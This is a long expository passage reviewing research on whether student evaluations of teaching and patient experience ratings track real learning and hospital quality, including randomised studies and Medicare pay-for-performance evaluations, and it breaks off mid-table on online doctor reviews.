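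Students often misjudge how much they learn from a lecture. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues showed each student one of two short videos in which an instructor explained the same scientific concept. In one, the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and spoke haltingly from notes. Students who saw the smooth version rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective. They also predicted that they would remember more, but they did not remember significantly more than the students who saw the halting version.

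In a second experiment, the researchers gave students a written script of the explanation to study after the video. Those who had seen the smooth version did not study for significantly less time. This is mildly reassuring, because the main danger of overconfidence is that students stop working too soon.

Fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information, and people tend to treat it as a sign that they will remember that information. According to research described in *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor*, making text larger or easier to read can raise people's confidence in their memory without improving it. The mistake is understandable because, outside the laboratory, a clear explanation is usually easier to learn from than a muddled one. Here, though, both instructors explained the concept equally clearly and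 differed only in delivery.

With longer lectures, the effect on ratings was similar, but the effect on confidence was less consistent. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues used a 22-minute lecture in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*. The smooth instructor again got better ratings and test scores didn't consistently differ, but students were not more confident overall. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues did find higher confidence, without better learning, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

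These results seem to conflict with those of Ware and Williams, whose lively lecturer did improve test scores. An earlier experiment by Coats and Smidchens, which Ware and Williams cite, also found that listeners learned more from a dynamic delivery of an identical script. One possible explanation is that people who watch a short video in a laboratory and expect a test concentrate whoever is speaking, just as the students whom Williams and Ware paid learned equally well from either delivery. Students in a real lecture can look at their phones instead, and may do so more when the lecturer is dull. Laboratory experiments may therefore underestimate how much a good manner helps.

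### Learning more while feeling less

In all these experiments, a better manner raised ratings and either improved learning or left it roughly the same. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, found a teaching method that moved ratings and learning in opposite directions.

Researchers took over two consecutive classes in introductory physics courses at Harvard and randomly assigned students to two rooms. In the first class, on static equilibrium, students in one room listened to a polished lecture and filled in a handout as the instructor solved problems. Students in the other room first tried the same problems in small groups while the instructor went round asking questions and helping, and the instructor then explained the same solutions. The rooms swapped methods for the next class, on fluids, so every student experienced both.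 The slides and handouts were identical, and both instructors had experience with both methods.

After each class, students rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". Other questions covered their enjoyment, the instructor's effectiveness and whether they wanted all their physics courses taught this way, so the combined measure resembles an ordinary student rating. The students then took a 12-question test, which another researcher had written from a list of learning objectives without seeing the slides.

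The 149 students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active classes than after lectures, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in an active class did better on the test than about 68% of students in a lecture, but rated their own learning lower than about 71% of them did.

The result compares two methods of teaching, not students within the same class, so it doesn't mean that the students who felt they had learned most had learned least. Among students with more prior knowledge of physics, the feeling of learning was a better guide to test scores, though the evidence for this was fairly weak. But a university that chose between the two methods by students' preference would have chosen the one that taught them less.

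Interviews with 17 of the students help explain why. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and ten worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students watching an expert solve a problem can follow each step and conclude that they could have done the same, and nothing in the lecture corrects this impression. Spending ten minutes stuck on the problem would show them what they don't understand, but the struggle feels like failing even though it helps them learn. Beginners are especially likely to misread that feeling because they don't yet know enough physics to check their own understanding.

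Deslauriers and colleagues also found that students who thought the instructor taught effectively reported a stronger feeling of learning, by about half a standard deviation. Once they controlled for students' views of the instructor, the teaching method no longer predicted the feeling of learning. Follow-up interviews showed that students mostly understood "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth. These results fit the fluency explanation, but they are weaker evidence than the main comparison, because a student who felt they had learned a lot might call the instructor effective for that reason.

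The size of the gap may depend on the students and on how unfamiliar the method is. These students had spent 11 weeks in classes that were mostly lectures, and the researchers deliberately said nothing to persuade them that active learning works. In a similar crossover trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in the active class and favoured it on all four questions. They already had a degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better at judging their own learning. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) randomised tutorial groups. Students in the active version had more knowledge and confidence but gave no better evaluations. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a difference in either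 direction.

Explaining the method to students may also help. In another physics course, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of term describing the evidence for active learning and why it can feel unproductive. By the end of term, over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning's effectiveness had significantly improved. There was no comparison class without the talk, and some students would probably have changed their minds anyway after a term of seeing their own results.

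### Chocolate and cookies

Ratings can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with teaching. Youmans and Jee (2007), in *Fudging the Numbers*, sent someone unconnected with the course to collect evaluations from six discussion sections and offer chocolate to three of them before handing out the forms. Students in those three sections gave more positive ratings. They had no reason to be grateful to the teacher, so the chocolate probably put them in a better mood. But with only six sections in the study, one or two unusually contented sections could have affected the result.

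Hessler and colleagues (2018), in *Availability of Cookies During an Academic Course Session Affects Evaluation of Teaching*, randomly allocated 118 medical students in an emergency medicine course to 20 groups and gave ten of the groups chocolate cookies during the session. The same teachers taught all the groups. Students given cookies rated the teachers 0.68 standard deviations higher, the course material 0.66 higher and the course overall 0.51 higher.

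Those effects are surprisingly large, about the same size as the difference between lectures and active classes in the Harvard experiment, and may be overestimates. Students in the same group influence each other's mood, so 20 groups provide less evidence than 118 independent students would. The teachers could also see the cookies and may have been more cheerful in those sessions. Because the experiment didn't measure learning, it can't rule out that students with cookies paid more attention.

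Even a smaller effect could matter to a lecturer's career, because average ratings differ less between classes than individual ratings do between students. If class averages varied half as much as individual ratings, an increase of half a standard deviation in individual ratings would be a full standard deviation in class averages. That would move an average lecturer to about the 84th percentile, although nobody's rank would change if every lecturer brought cookies.

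Less deliberate influences on ratings may be just as common. For example, *Student evaluations of teaching and the development of a comprehensive measure* notes that students often give more positive ratings at the end of the week. Such differences add noise to ratings but don't give lecturers a reason to teach worse.

### From a single class to a whole course

These experiments show that ratings can rise without any improvement in learning, and in one case while learning falls. They don't establish how large the effect is after a full semester. Students who rate a real course have usually seen the teacher many times, and they may have received marks that corrected their first impressions. Williams and Ware showed students two lectures by the same actor and got much the same results as with one, but students see far less of a teacher in two short videos than in a semester.

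Evidence from real courses suggests that some of the effect lasts. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. Students were not randomly assigned to these courses, which may have differed in other ways. The study also links part of the gap to how well instructors guided the activities, so some students may have been complaining about active learning done badly. Stronger evidence would require randomly assigning students to teachers and following them long enough to measure what they retained.

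The experiments also can't show whether teachers exploit these effects, because the actor and the instructors were doing what the researchers told them to do. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a finding that a third of instructors who try active teaching eventually return to lecturing, and that many of them give student complaints as the reason. This suggests that students' disapproval can push teachers towards a method that teaches students less. But active classes can also take more preparation, and a lecturer who is tired of the extra work may find it easier to blame the students.

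## Studies in which chance assigned the teacher or the hospital

Some institutions assign people to a teacher or a hospital almost at random, for reasons unrelated to research. Able students then can't seek out popular teachers, and sicker patients don't concentrate at particular hospitals. Each teacher or hospital gets roughly the same mix of people, even in characteristics that nobody measured and researchers couldn't adjust for.

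### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. Students there take about 30 compulsory courses in sections of about 20 students. The registrar's software assigns them to sections at random, except that it spreads women and recruited athletes evenly. Everyone taking a course follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam at the same time. Carrell and West ran 160 statistical tests for signs that the software had distributed ability unevenly. Four found such signs, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance.

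Carrell and West concentrated on introductory calculus because its marking left the least room for favouritism. One teacher marked question 1 for every student, another marked question 2, and so on, and teachers couldn't set their own quizzes for credit. Calculus is also a prerequisite for several courses that all students must take whatever their major, including physics, statistics and aeronautics, so a bad calculus teacher can't look better by putting weak students off the subject.

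### Separating current from later learning

Each calculus teacher gets two scores. The first is how well their students did in calculus compared with other teachers' students that semester, after adjusting for characteristics such as entrance test scores. The second is how well the same students did in the follow-on courses. The software assigned students to new teachers at random for those courses, so the former students of different calculus teachers had, on average, equally good teachers. As a check, Carrell and West also estimated how much the later teachers affected students' earlier calculus marks. They found practically no effect, as they should have, since the students had already taken the calculus exam.

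Both effects are small. Students whose calculus teacher was one standard deviation better than average scored about 5% of a standard deviation higher, or roughly half a mark out of 100. The effect on later courses was about the same size, but it mostly came from different teachers. Carrell and West write a teacher's effect on later courses as:

later effect = ρ × current effect + extra

Here ρ is the share of the gain in calculus marks that lasts (1 if all of it does), and the extra is anything useful that the calculus exam missed, such as a deeper understanding of the concepts. Carrell and West estimate ρ at −0.14, meaning that teachers whose students did well in calculus tended to have students who did slightly worse afterwards. But the estimate is very imprecise. The confidence interval for the covariance behind it corresponds to values of ρ from about −1.8 to 1.5, so the data don't rule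 out that the gain lasts in full.

### Ratings and later results

Carrell and West then compared both scores with teachers' average ratings over their careers. The table gives the change in a teacher's effect, in standard deviations, that goes with one extra rating point.

| Question on the form | Effect on calculus marks | Effect on later marks |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organised instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
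| Value of questions and problems raised | +0.70 | −0.59 |
| Knowledge of the material | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| The course as a whole | +0.49 | −0.39 |
| Amount you learned | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| Effectiveness in helping me learn | +0.54 | −0.45 |

All the figures in the first column are statistically significant at the 5% level. Three of the six in the second column are too, and the other three are significant only at the looser 10% level. Asking students how much they had learned worked no better than asking them about the teacher.

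One extra rating point goes with marks in later courses that are lower by about a fifth of a mark out of 100, a tiny loss for an individual student. The problem is bigger for a university that uses ratings to choose between teachers. Carrell and West's ranking of teachers by ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the ranking by calculus marks and −0.31 with the ranking by marks in later courses. At those values, the higher-rated of two teachers would be better for calculus marks about 62% of the time, but better for marks in later courses only about 40% of the time.

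The most quoted example is the teacher who ranked last of 91 for students' later learning but sixth for ratings and seventh for calculus marks. It is weak evidence, because Carrell and West picked it as an illustration, and whoever comes last in a ranking of noisy estimates has probably also been unlucky.

The negative results may also be partly a product of the method. The rank correlation between teachers' estimated effects on calculus marks and on later marks is −0.68, although the main model implies a correlation of only about −0.15. Some sections do unusually well or badly for reasons other than the teacher, and in these data they did so both in calculus and afterwards. The model therefore attributes a rise in both marks mostly to luck and gives more weight to any gap between a section's calculus marks and its later marks. A gap raises one of the teacher's estimates and lowers the other.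 A rough calculation from the published variances suggests that the two sets of estimates would have a correlation of about −0.4 even if the true effects were unrelated. The link between ratings and later marks relies on the same estimates, so it may be exaggerated too.

In a more cautious 2008 version of the paper, Carrell and West described ratings across all the subjects they studied as "poor predictors" of results in follow-on courses. That is probably the safer reading of the Air Force data.

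### Bocconi University

A second study, at a civilian university, also found a negative relationship. *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) used records from Bocconi, a private university in Milan that specialises in economics, management and law. The detailed 2011 version of the paper followed 1,206 students who entered in 1998. Bocconi randomly assigned these students to a new class for each compulsory course, so their classmates and teacher changed every time. It assigned later entrants to one group for all of a year's courses, which makes it impossible to separate one teacher's effect from another's.

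The classes were much larger than the Air Force Academy's, typically with well over 100 students. Teachers of the same course covered the same material, and their students sat the same exam. In the last week or so of term, before the exam, students rated the overall quality of teaching from 0 to 10. The forms were anonymous, but each carried a class number, so the researchers could calculate an average rating for each of 230 classes.

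Braga and colleagues measured a teacher's effectiveness by how well the students did in their other compulsory courses from that term onwards. They adjusted for students' ability and family income, class size and make-up, time of day and room. They also adjusted for the teacher's age, sex, rank and research record, so their measure covers only differences between teachers that these characteristics don't explain.

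On average, having the best rather than the worst teacher in one course raised students' marks in other courses by 0.23 standard deviations, or about 3% of the average mark. Braga and colleagues used the relationship between marks and starting salaries to estimate that this increase was worth 160 to 200 euros a year.

More effective teachers got lower ratings for overall quality, clarity and the ability to generate interest. Teachers whose students did well in the teacher's own exam got higher ratings. This is the same pattern as at the Air Force Academy, but its strength is hard to determine. Braga and colleagues write that a teacher one standard deviation more effective than average would be rated about half a standard deviation lower, which would put an otherwise average teacher at the 31st percentile of ratings. But effectiveness explained only about 2% of the remaining variation in ratings,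 a correlation of about −0.14, which would put the same teacher at about the 44th percentile. The second figure seems more plausible because it also fits the wide margin of error around the estimate.

Students could have undermined the lottery by attending a friend's or a better teacher's class instead of their own. Braga and colleagues checked for this using students' complaints about overcrowding. When they left out the five courses where one class was much more crowded than another, the negative relationship between effectiveness and overall ratings was slightly stronger. Including the roughly 10% of students who had not finished their degrees made little difference to the measure of effectiveness.

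Pellizzari has claimed that course evaluations may measure, and therefore motivate, the opposite of good teaching, according to WUTC (2014), an American public radio station. The Bocconi data give some support to the claim about measurement but don't test the claim about motivation. Testing that would require comparing teachers who have more to gain from ratings with those who have less.

### A more favourable result from Toronto

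Compulsory follow-on courses allow a fair test, but the test can't show whether popular teachers encourage students to take more of the subject. Hoffmann and Oreopoulos (2009), in *Professor Qualities and Student Achievement*, studied first-year students in Toronto, who had more choice. According to Carrell and West's summary, teachers' ratings there affected whether students dropped a course and whether they took later courses in the same subject.

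If well-rated teachers keep students interested in chemistry, for example, some will learn a lot of chemistry they would otherwise have missed, and neither the Air Force nor the Bocconi study would measure that learning. However, Toronto did not assign students to teachers at random, so some of the relationship may exist because students who already liked a subject chose particular teachers. Students may also take more of a subject because a teacher made it seem easy.

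### Teaching to the exam

Nobody observed the classes, and Carrell and West say they can only speculate about why better-rated teachers had students who did worse later. One possibility is that these teachers concentrated on the exam. All the calculus teachers saw it in advance, so they could teach either the types of problem on it or the ideas behind them. Students of teachers with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus and better in later courses than students of newer teachers. Experienced teachers may cover more than the exam requires, while a young officer in a first teaching job may keep to what is on it.

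Braga and colleagues turned the idea into a model. A teacher's style μ runs from 0, for someone who only drills students for the exam, to 1, for someone who only teaches the subject properly. A student's exam mark is:

mark = μ × h(e) + (1 − μ) × d

Here e is the student's effort, h(e) is the mark this effort earns under proper teaching, and d is the mark every student gets from drilling, without any effort. Students want high marks but dislike work, which is less of a burden for more able students, so their satisfaction is the mark minus e²/2η, where η is their ability.

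Suppose that h(e) is 2√e and d is 2.5. Under proper teaching, a weaker student, with η = 1, is most satisfied when putting in 1 unit of effort. This earns a mark of 2, and subtracting 0.5 for the effort leaves a satisfaction of 1.5. An abler student, with η = 8, is most satisfied when putting in 4 units. This earns a mark of 4, and subtracting 1 for the effort leaves a satisfaction of 3. Drilling would give both students a satisfaction of 2.5. The abler student therefore prefers proper teaching and the weaker student prefers drilling, even though drilling teaches neither of them anything useful for later courses.

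If this is right, ratings should be less misleading in classes with many able students. Braga and colleagues found some evidence of this. In the quarter of classes with the most high scorers on the entrance test, the negative relationship between teachers' effectiveness and their overall ratings was only about a quarter as strong as in all classes together. But that group had only 56 classes, and the relationship didn't weaken at all in the classes just below it. The result still fits the Harvard physics experiment, in which students who already knew more physics seemed to be better judges of what they had learned.

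Another assumption of the model is that students rate how satisfied they feel, not how good the teaching was. To support this, Braga and colleagues matched the questionnaires to the weather on the day students filled them in. Ratings of overall quality were nearly 0.9 points lower on rainy days, although students gave them before that day's lecture and were supposed to be judging the whole term. Mood is an obvious explanation for the lower ratings on rainy days, but it less easily explains why ratings were about 0.7 points higher on foggy days. Some of these weather effects may be due to chance.

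### Easy marking and students who catch up

Generous marking could explain why highly rated teachers' students get better marks in the current course but not in later ones. It can't explain this pattern in calculus at the Air Force Academy, where no teacher controlled their own students' marks. It may have contributed at Bocconi, where teachers usually marked their own classes' papers and a coordinator checked only for large discrepancies. Braga and colleagues mention that teachers of the core statistics course normally swapped papers at random, and that average marks rose substantially in the one year they didn't. Bocconi students rated their teachers before the exam, but they may have known which teachers marked generously. Since the same pattern appeared at the Air Force Academy, generous marking is unlikely to be the main explanation.

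It is harder to rule out that students compensate for a weak teacher. A student who learned little calculus and got a poor mark might work harder the next year. The weak teacher would then look effective, even though the students were right to give a low rating. Carrell and West raise this possibility but don't test it. Braga and colleagues recalculated teachers' effectiveness after adjusting for students' marks in all their earlier courses, and the new estimates were strongly correlated with the original ones. This is some evidence against compensation by students who got a bad mark, but weaker evidence against compensation by students who passed comfortably, realised that the lectures had been useless and bought a better textbook.

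The results for current marks partly support ratings. When students were assigned at random, ratings predicted exam results in the same course somewhat better than they did on average in the multisection studies. Students may be quite good at telling which teachers will get them through the exam. But the two studies suggest that a teacher's success at this is a poor, and possibly slightly misleading, guide to how well that teacher will prepare them for the next course.

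### Ambulances and hospitals

Researchers can't usually assign patients to hospitals by lottery, but in an emergency, chance can affect which hospital a patient goes to. *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2019) uses the fact that several ambulance companies often serve the same area. Dispatchers may send companies in rotation or send the nearest vehicle, and a neighbouring company may step in when the usual one is busy, so which company responds should not depend on how ill the patient is. But companies tend to take patients to different hospitals. In New York neighbourhoods with a public hospital, fire department ambulances took 64% of their patients there, while private non-profit ambulances took only 29%.

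Doyle and colleagues analysed 546,700 emergency admissions of Medicare patients between 2008 and 2012. They chose 29 conditions, such as strokes and broken hips, that leave people little choice about going to hospital. They compared patients who had the same diagnosis and were picked up in the same postcode from the same kind of place, such as a nursing home, but by different ambulance companies.

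Suppose one company usually takes its other patients to hospitals that score 10 points higher for patient experience. Its next patient will go to a hospital that scores only about 6 points higher on average, because some patients would go to the same hospital whichever company drove them. If 1.7 percentage points fewer of the company's patients die within a year, a 10-point difference in hospital scores corresponds to 1.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.8 percentage points fewer deaths. These are roughly the study's figures.

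The hospital scores came from HCAHPS and from clinical measures of how often staff gave recommended treatments, how many patients died and how many were readmitted. The table gives the results for patient experience alone. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, associated with a score 10 points (two standard deviations) higher.

| Comparison | Readmitted within 30 days | Died within 30 days | Died within a year |
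|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statistical adjustment | −1.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Using ambulance companies | −2.1 | −0.6 (not significant) | −2.8 |
| Using ambulance companies, with the other three measures held constant | −1.6 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | −2.1 (not significant) |

About 37% of these patients died within a year, so a fall of 2.8 percentage points means roughly one fewer death for every 13 that would otherwise occur. The range of uncertainty is wide, from about 0.6 to 5 points. For patients with heart attacks, pneumonia or heart failure, the estimated fall was 6.3 points, with an even wider range.

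Patients' answers may add something to the clinical measures. In the last row, the estimates for readmission and one-year deaths fall by only about a quarter, but they are too imprecise to be sure. A regulator who already had the other three scores would therefore learn less from patients' answers than the second row suggests.

The comparison is fair only if the companies carried similar patients and didn't affect who survived. Patients were similar in most respects, but companies that favoured better-rated hospitals carried slightly fewer people with dementia, by 1.3 percentage points. Even if dementia raised the risk of death within a year by 30 points, that would account for only 0.4 of the 2.8 points. These companies also used paramedic-level crews more often, which Doyle and colleagues adjusted for. Better care in the ambulance is also an unlikely explanation because their earlier work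 found that differences in deaths between companies' patients appeared over time, not on the first day.

The study avoids the main problems with Fenton's finding that the most satisfied patients were more likely to die. Each hospital's score came from earlier patients, so a patient's own illness or tendency to rate generously couldn't influence it. But a patient assigned by chance to a better-rated hospital also gets its nurses, equipment and surgeons, and any of these could explain the better results, so raising the score alone wouldn't necessarily save lives.

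Doyle and colleagues conclude that the scores are good enough to help set hospitals' payments. Their data don't support going that far, because nearly all the patients arrived before October 2012, when HCAHPS scores began to affect what Medicare paid. The scores were informative when hospitals had less to gain from raising them, but according to Goodhart's law they could become less informative once payments depend on them.

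### Why teachers and hospitals give different answers

The simplest explanation for the difference is that a teacher is one person and a hospital is a large organisation. Ratings and quality rise together if people differ mainly in how much effort they make, but not if they differ mainly in how they divide it, as in the worked example of the two doctors. Some hospitals are better staffed and better run than others in nearly every respect, so their patients notice better care and are also more likely to survive. Teachers of the same course share a syllabus, an exam and often a timetable, so much of the remaining difference between them is in how they divide class time between the exam and the subject.

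Good teaching also demands more of the person who gives the rating. In the Harvard physics classes, the struggle that helped students learn also lowered the ratings they gave. Someone with a broken hip mostly wants what is good for them: pain relief, a nurse who comes when called and clear instructions for taking their medicine at home. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, treating patients well in emergency care often pleases them too, but a teacher may have to choose between using an hour to please students and using it to teach them. Good treatment probably doesn't please patients in every part of medicine. Physiotherapy after a hip operation hurts, and a patient might prefer a therapist who lets them rest.

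The questionnaires also differ, since HCAHPS is mostly about experience and student forms mix experience with satisfaction. This probably explains less, because the Air Force form covered specifics such as clear and organised teaching, and those answers predicted later results no better than the overall ratings did. The length of follow-up doesn't explain the difference. In hospitals the benefit was clearer after a year than after 30 days, whereas in calculus the relationship reversed once students moved on to other courses.

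Finally, the hospital study leaves out most of the situations in which pleasing patients is likely to harm them. People who arrive by ambulance with a stroke seldom ask for unnecessary scans or antibiotics. The closest medical equivalent of the calculus study would randomly assign patients to individual doctors within one practice and compare the doctors' ratings with how often they prescribed unnecessary drugs.

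## What changed when ratings began to count: hospital payment and online reviews

In October 2012, Medicare began basing part of what it pays hospitals on their HCAHPS scores, but several hundred hospitals were not included. Researchers can therefore compare hospitals that gained a financial reason to raise their ratings with hospitals that didn't.

### How Medicare pays for patient experience

Under Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, CMS withholds 2% of the basic amount it pays each participating hospital for inpatient stays, then redistributes all the withheld money according to each hospital's total performance score. HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), a guide for hospital finance staff, puts the pool at about $1.9 billion for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. CMS estimates that, of 2,448 hospitals, 51.7% will gain money and 48.3% will lose it.

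*Moneyball in Medicare* (Norton, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that CMS withheld 1% of hospitals' Medicare payments in the first year and raised this in steps to 2% by fiscal 2017. Patient experience made up 30% of the total score in fiscal 2014. It now makes up 25%, as do clinical outcomes (mainly deaths within 30 days), safety (mainly infections) and spending, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024).

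Patients would choose different weights. Trenaman, Harrison and Hoch (2023), in *Medicare Beneficiaries' Perspectives on the Quality of Hospital Care*, surveyed 1,025 people on Medicare about what matters when choosing a hospital. Their answers implied a weight of 21% for patient experience and 49% for clinical outcomes.

For fiscal 2027, CMS scores hospitals on six aspects of patient experience, such as communication with nurses and the overall rating, using answers from patients treated in 2025. Only the most favourable answers count, according to HCAHPS (2024), the survey's official website. A hospital gains if a patient answers "always" instead of "usually", but not "usually" instead of "never". For the overall rating, only a 9 or a 10 counts.

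A hospital earns points on each aspect for attainment or improvement, whichever gives more. It gets no attainment points if it scores below the median of all hospitals in an earlier year, and 10 if it matches the average of the top tenth. It can get up to 9 points for improving on its own earlier score. CMS scales the total for the six aspects to a maximum of 80 and adds up to 20 points for consistency, which a hospital receives in full if no aspect is below the median.

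### What three percentage points are worth

Suppose a hospital receives $40 million a year in basic inpatient payments from Medicare, about the average for the programme, and CMS withholds $800,000 of it. The hospital is above the median on every aspect, and the share of its patients who give an overall rating of 9 or 10 rises from 72% to 75%.

For this question, the median is 68.79% and the average of the top tenth is 83.97%, so the rise adds about two attainment points. After scaling, these become 2.7 points out of 100 for patient experience. Patient experience is a quarter of the hospital's total score, so the total rises by 0.67 points.

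Federal regulations (eCFR) make payment proportional to the total score and set the rate so that the programme pays out all the money it withheld. A hospital with an average score therefore gets back the $800,000 withheld from it. Assuming an average score of 35, each point is worth about $23,000, and the improvement in the overall rating earns the hospital about $15,000, or 0.04% of its basic Medicare payments.

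A similar improvement on all six aspects would earn a hospital about $91,000, roughly one nurse's salary. Hiring one more nurse to raise ratings would therefore use up about the whole reward. Cheaper changes, such as reminding staff to introduce themselves, could still pay for themselves.

### Ratings inside and outside the programme

Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues (2017), in *Patient hospital experience improved modestly*, compared 3,033 hospitals in the programme with 419 outside it. Of those 419, 379 were critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, and 40 were in Maryland, which has its own payment system. The table shows the yearly rise, in percentage points, in the share of patients who gave a 9 or 10. The later period starts in 2011 because CMS based its first payments on ratings from about that time.

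| | 2008–2011 | 2011–2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the programme | 1.51 | 0.56 | −0.95 |
| Hospitals outside it | 1.28 | 0.47 | −0.81 |
| Difference | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.14 |

Difference-in-differences uses all four figures. It treats the slowdown at hospitals outside the programme (−0.81) as an estimate of what would have happened anyway, and subtracts it from the slowdown at hospitals in the programme (−0.95). The remaining −0.14 is the estimated effect of payment. From the top row alone, payment would appear to have slowed improvement by nearly a percentage point a year, and from the second column alone, it would appear to have sped improvement up slightly.

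The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.30, so payment may have had no effect. Even at the top of that range, it would have added only about 0.9 percentage points over three years.

Ratings in both groups had been rising at similar rates before 2011, which makes the comparison more trustworthy. Papanicolas and colleagues also found much the same result when they compared only hospitals of similar size, ownership and location.

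Their data also offer a check on whether hospitals found a way to raise only the scores that earn them money. The overall rating affects a hospital's payment, but the question about whether patients would recommend the hospital doesn't. If hospitals had raised only the scores tied to payment, the overall rating should have improved more than the recommendation score among hospitals in the programme. It didn't, and improvement slowed for both. The check would probably miss anything that puts patients in a generous mood, since the same patients answer both questions and both scores would rise.

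Most of the improvement came after CMS started publishing the scores in 2008 and before it started paying for them. In a news item from AONL, an association of nurse leaders, Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association gives this earlier publicity as a reason payment seemed to add so little. Hospitals may also have started early because they knew payment was coming. Either way, these studies measure the effect of adding money to publicity. Publicity also rewards high ratings, because hospitals want to attract patients and look better than their neighbours, and it may have influenced them more than the money did.

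### Deaths after the programme began

Papanicolas and colleagues cite Ryan and colleagues' 2015 evaluation of the programme's first year, which also found no effect on patient experience. Thomas's *Study: Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Falls Short of Goals* describes a four-year follow-up, led by Ryan and published in 2017, that included clinical results. The follow-up found that patient experience improved slightly less at hospitals in the programme than at similar hospitals outside it, but the difference was 0.09 standard deviations and could easily have been chance. The programme also did not significantly improve how often staff followed recommended procedures.

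Among patients with pneumonia, but not those with heart attacks or heart failure, deaths within 30 days fell significantly more at hospitals in the programme than at those outside it. The larger fall for pneumonia is unlikely to be pure chance, but it may be due to a difference between the two groups other than the programme. The hospitals outside the programme in this study were all critical access hospitals, which are much smaller and can choose whether to report their results.

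*Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* (Banerjee, McCormick and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by comparing two groups of hospitals, 1,902 in total, that were all in the programme. In one group, Medicare patients accounted for an average of 61% of the days patients spent in hospital, compared with 41% in the other. The first group had more to gain or lose, so any effect should have been larger there.

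The table shows the estimated effect on deaths within 30 days, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative figure means deaths fell more, or rose less, where the incentive was stronger.

| Condition | Ryan and colleagues: in the programme or outside it | Banerjee and colleagues: more or less dependent on Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | −0.28 (−1.72 to 1.15) | 0.03 (−0.13 to 0.19) |
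| Heart failure | −0.21 (−0.53 to 0.11) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.16) |
| Pneumonia | −0.43 (−0.71 to −0.15) | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.27) |

The second comparison casts doubt on the benefit for pneumonia. If the programme's effect is proportional to a hospital's dependence on Medicare, a fall of 0.43 points at an average hospital should produce a gap of about 0.19 points between Banerjee's two groups. The confidence interval excludes a gap that large. Banerjee and colleagues found significant increases in deaths in some subgroups, such as heart attack patients at small hospitals, but they tested many subgroups, so this is only weak evidence of harm.

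A later evaluation, *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* (2022), covered this programme and two others, which penalise hospitals for readmissions and for harm such as infections. It used records from 14 states for 2007 to 2016 and found no consistent improvements. Many hospitals faced all three programmes at once, so their effects would be hard to separate.

This evidence doesn't suggest that paying for patient experience increased deaths, but it is a weak test of that possibility. The programme has also rewarded low death rates since fiscal 2014, so a hospital that neglected clinical care to please patients would have risked losing money on that part of its score. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, Medicare pays for both tasks. A company that pays doctors only for their star ratings doesn't have this protection.

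Deaths within 30 days are also a poor measure of the harm that critics expect. A hospital could agree to many unnecessary scans, or overprescribe opioids to improve its scores on the pain questions then in the survey, without detectably increasing deaths from pneumonia.

### Hospitals with more to gain

The reward for improving varies widely between hospitals. A hospital where 84% of patients give a 9 or 10 gets all ten attainment points for the overall rating, and reaching 90% earns it nothing more. A hospital just above the median can earn points with almost every improvement.

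*Economic Incentives in Pay-for-Performance Programs* (Norton, 2024) summarises research that uses these differences. For each hospital, Norton's team calculated how much its total score would rise if it moved up a tenth of the national ranking on a given measure. They then tested whether hospitals improved more on the measures where they had more to gain, and found a significant effect on seven of 15 measures.

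The calculation also showed that, for about a third of hospitals, one more death among heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia patients would not have reduced future payments. Among the rest, the median financial benefit of preventing a death was under $10,000.

In a follow-up, also called *Moneyball in Medicare*, Norton, Lawton and Li (2020) studied about 2,700 hospitals from 2015 to 2018. Performance improved noticeably when a hospital had even a little to gain rather than nothing, and improved further with larger rewards. This suggests that small rewards can work, but the study covered only survival and spending, so it doesn't show that small rewards lead hospitals to treat patients differently to raise their ratings.

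These findings seem to conflict with the evaluations that found almost no effect. Both could be true if hospitals moved effort towards the measures that paid them most and away from others, leaving average performance about the same. This would be a mild version of the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. It's also possible that payment caused only some of the improvement. How much a hospital can gain depends partly on its past results, and hospitals that have just had an unlucky year tend to improve anyway.

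### Online reviews of doctors

Online reviews reward doctors more directly than HCAHPS does, because patients can choose a doctor by star rating. Chen matched 36,787 American doctors on the review site Yelp with their Medicare records. The reviews are mainly about manners, waiting times and the office. Hired readers classified a random sample and found information about service in 81% of the reviews and about clinical care in 44%, counting only those on which two readers agreed.

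Higher-rated doctors nevertheless did slightly better on clinical measures. The table shows the difference that goes with five stars instead of one.

| Measure | Average | Difference between five stars and one |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor has passed the specialty's voluntary board exam | 73% | +12 points |
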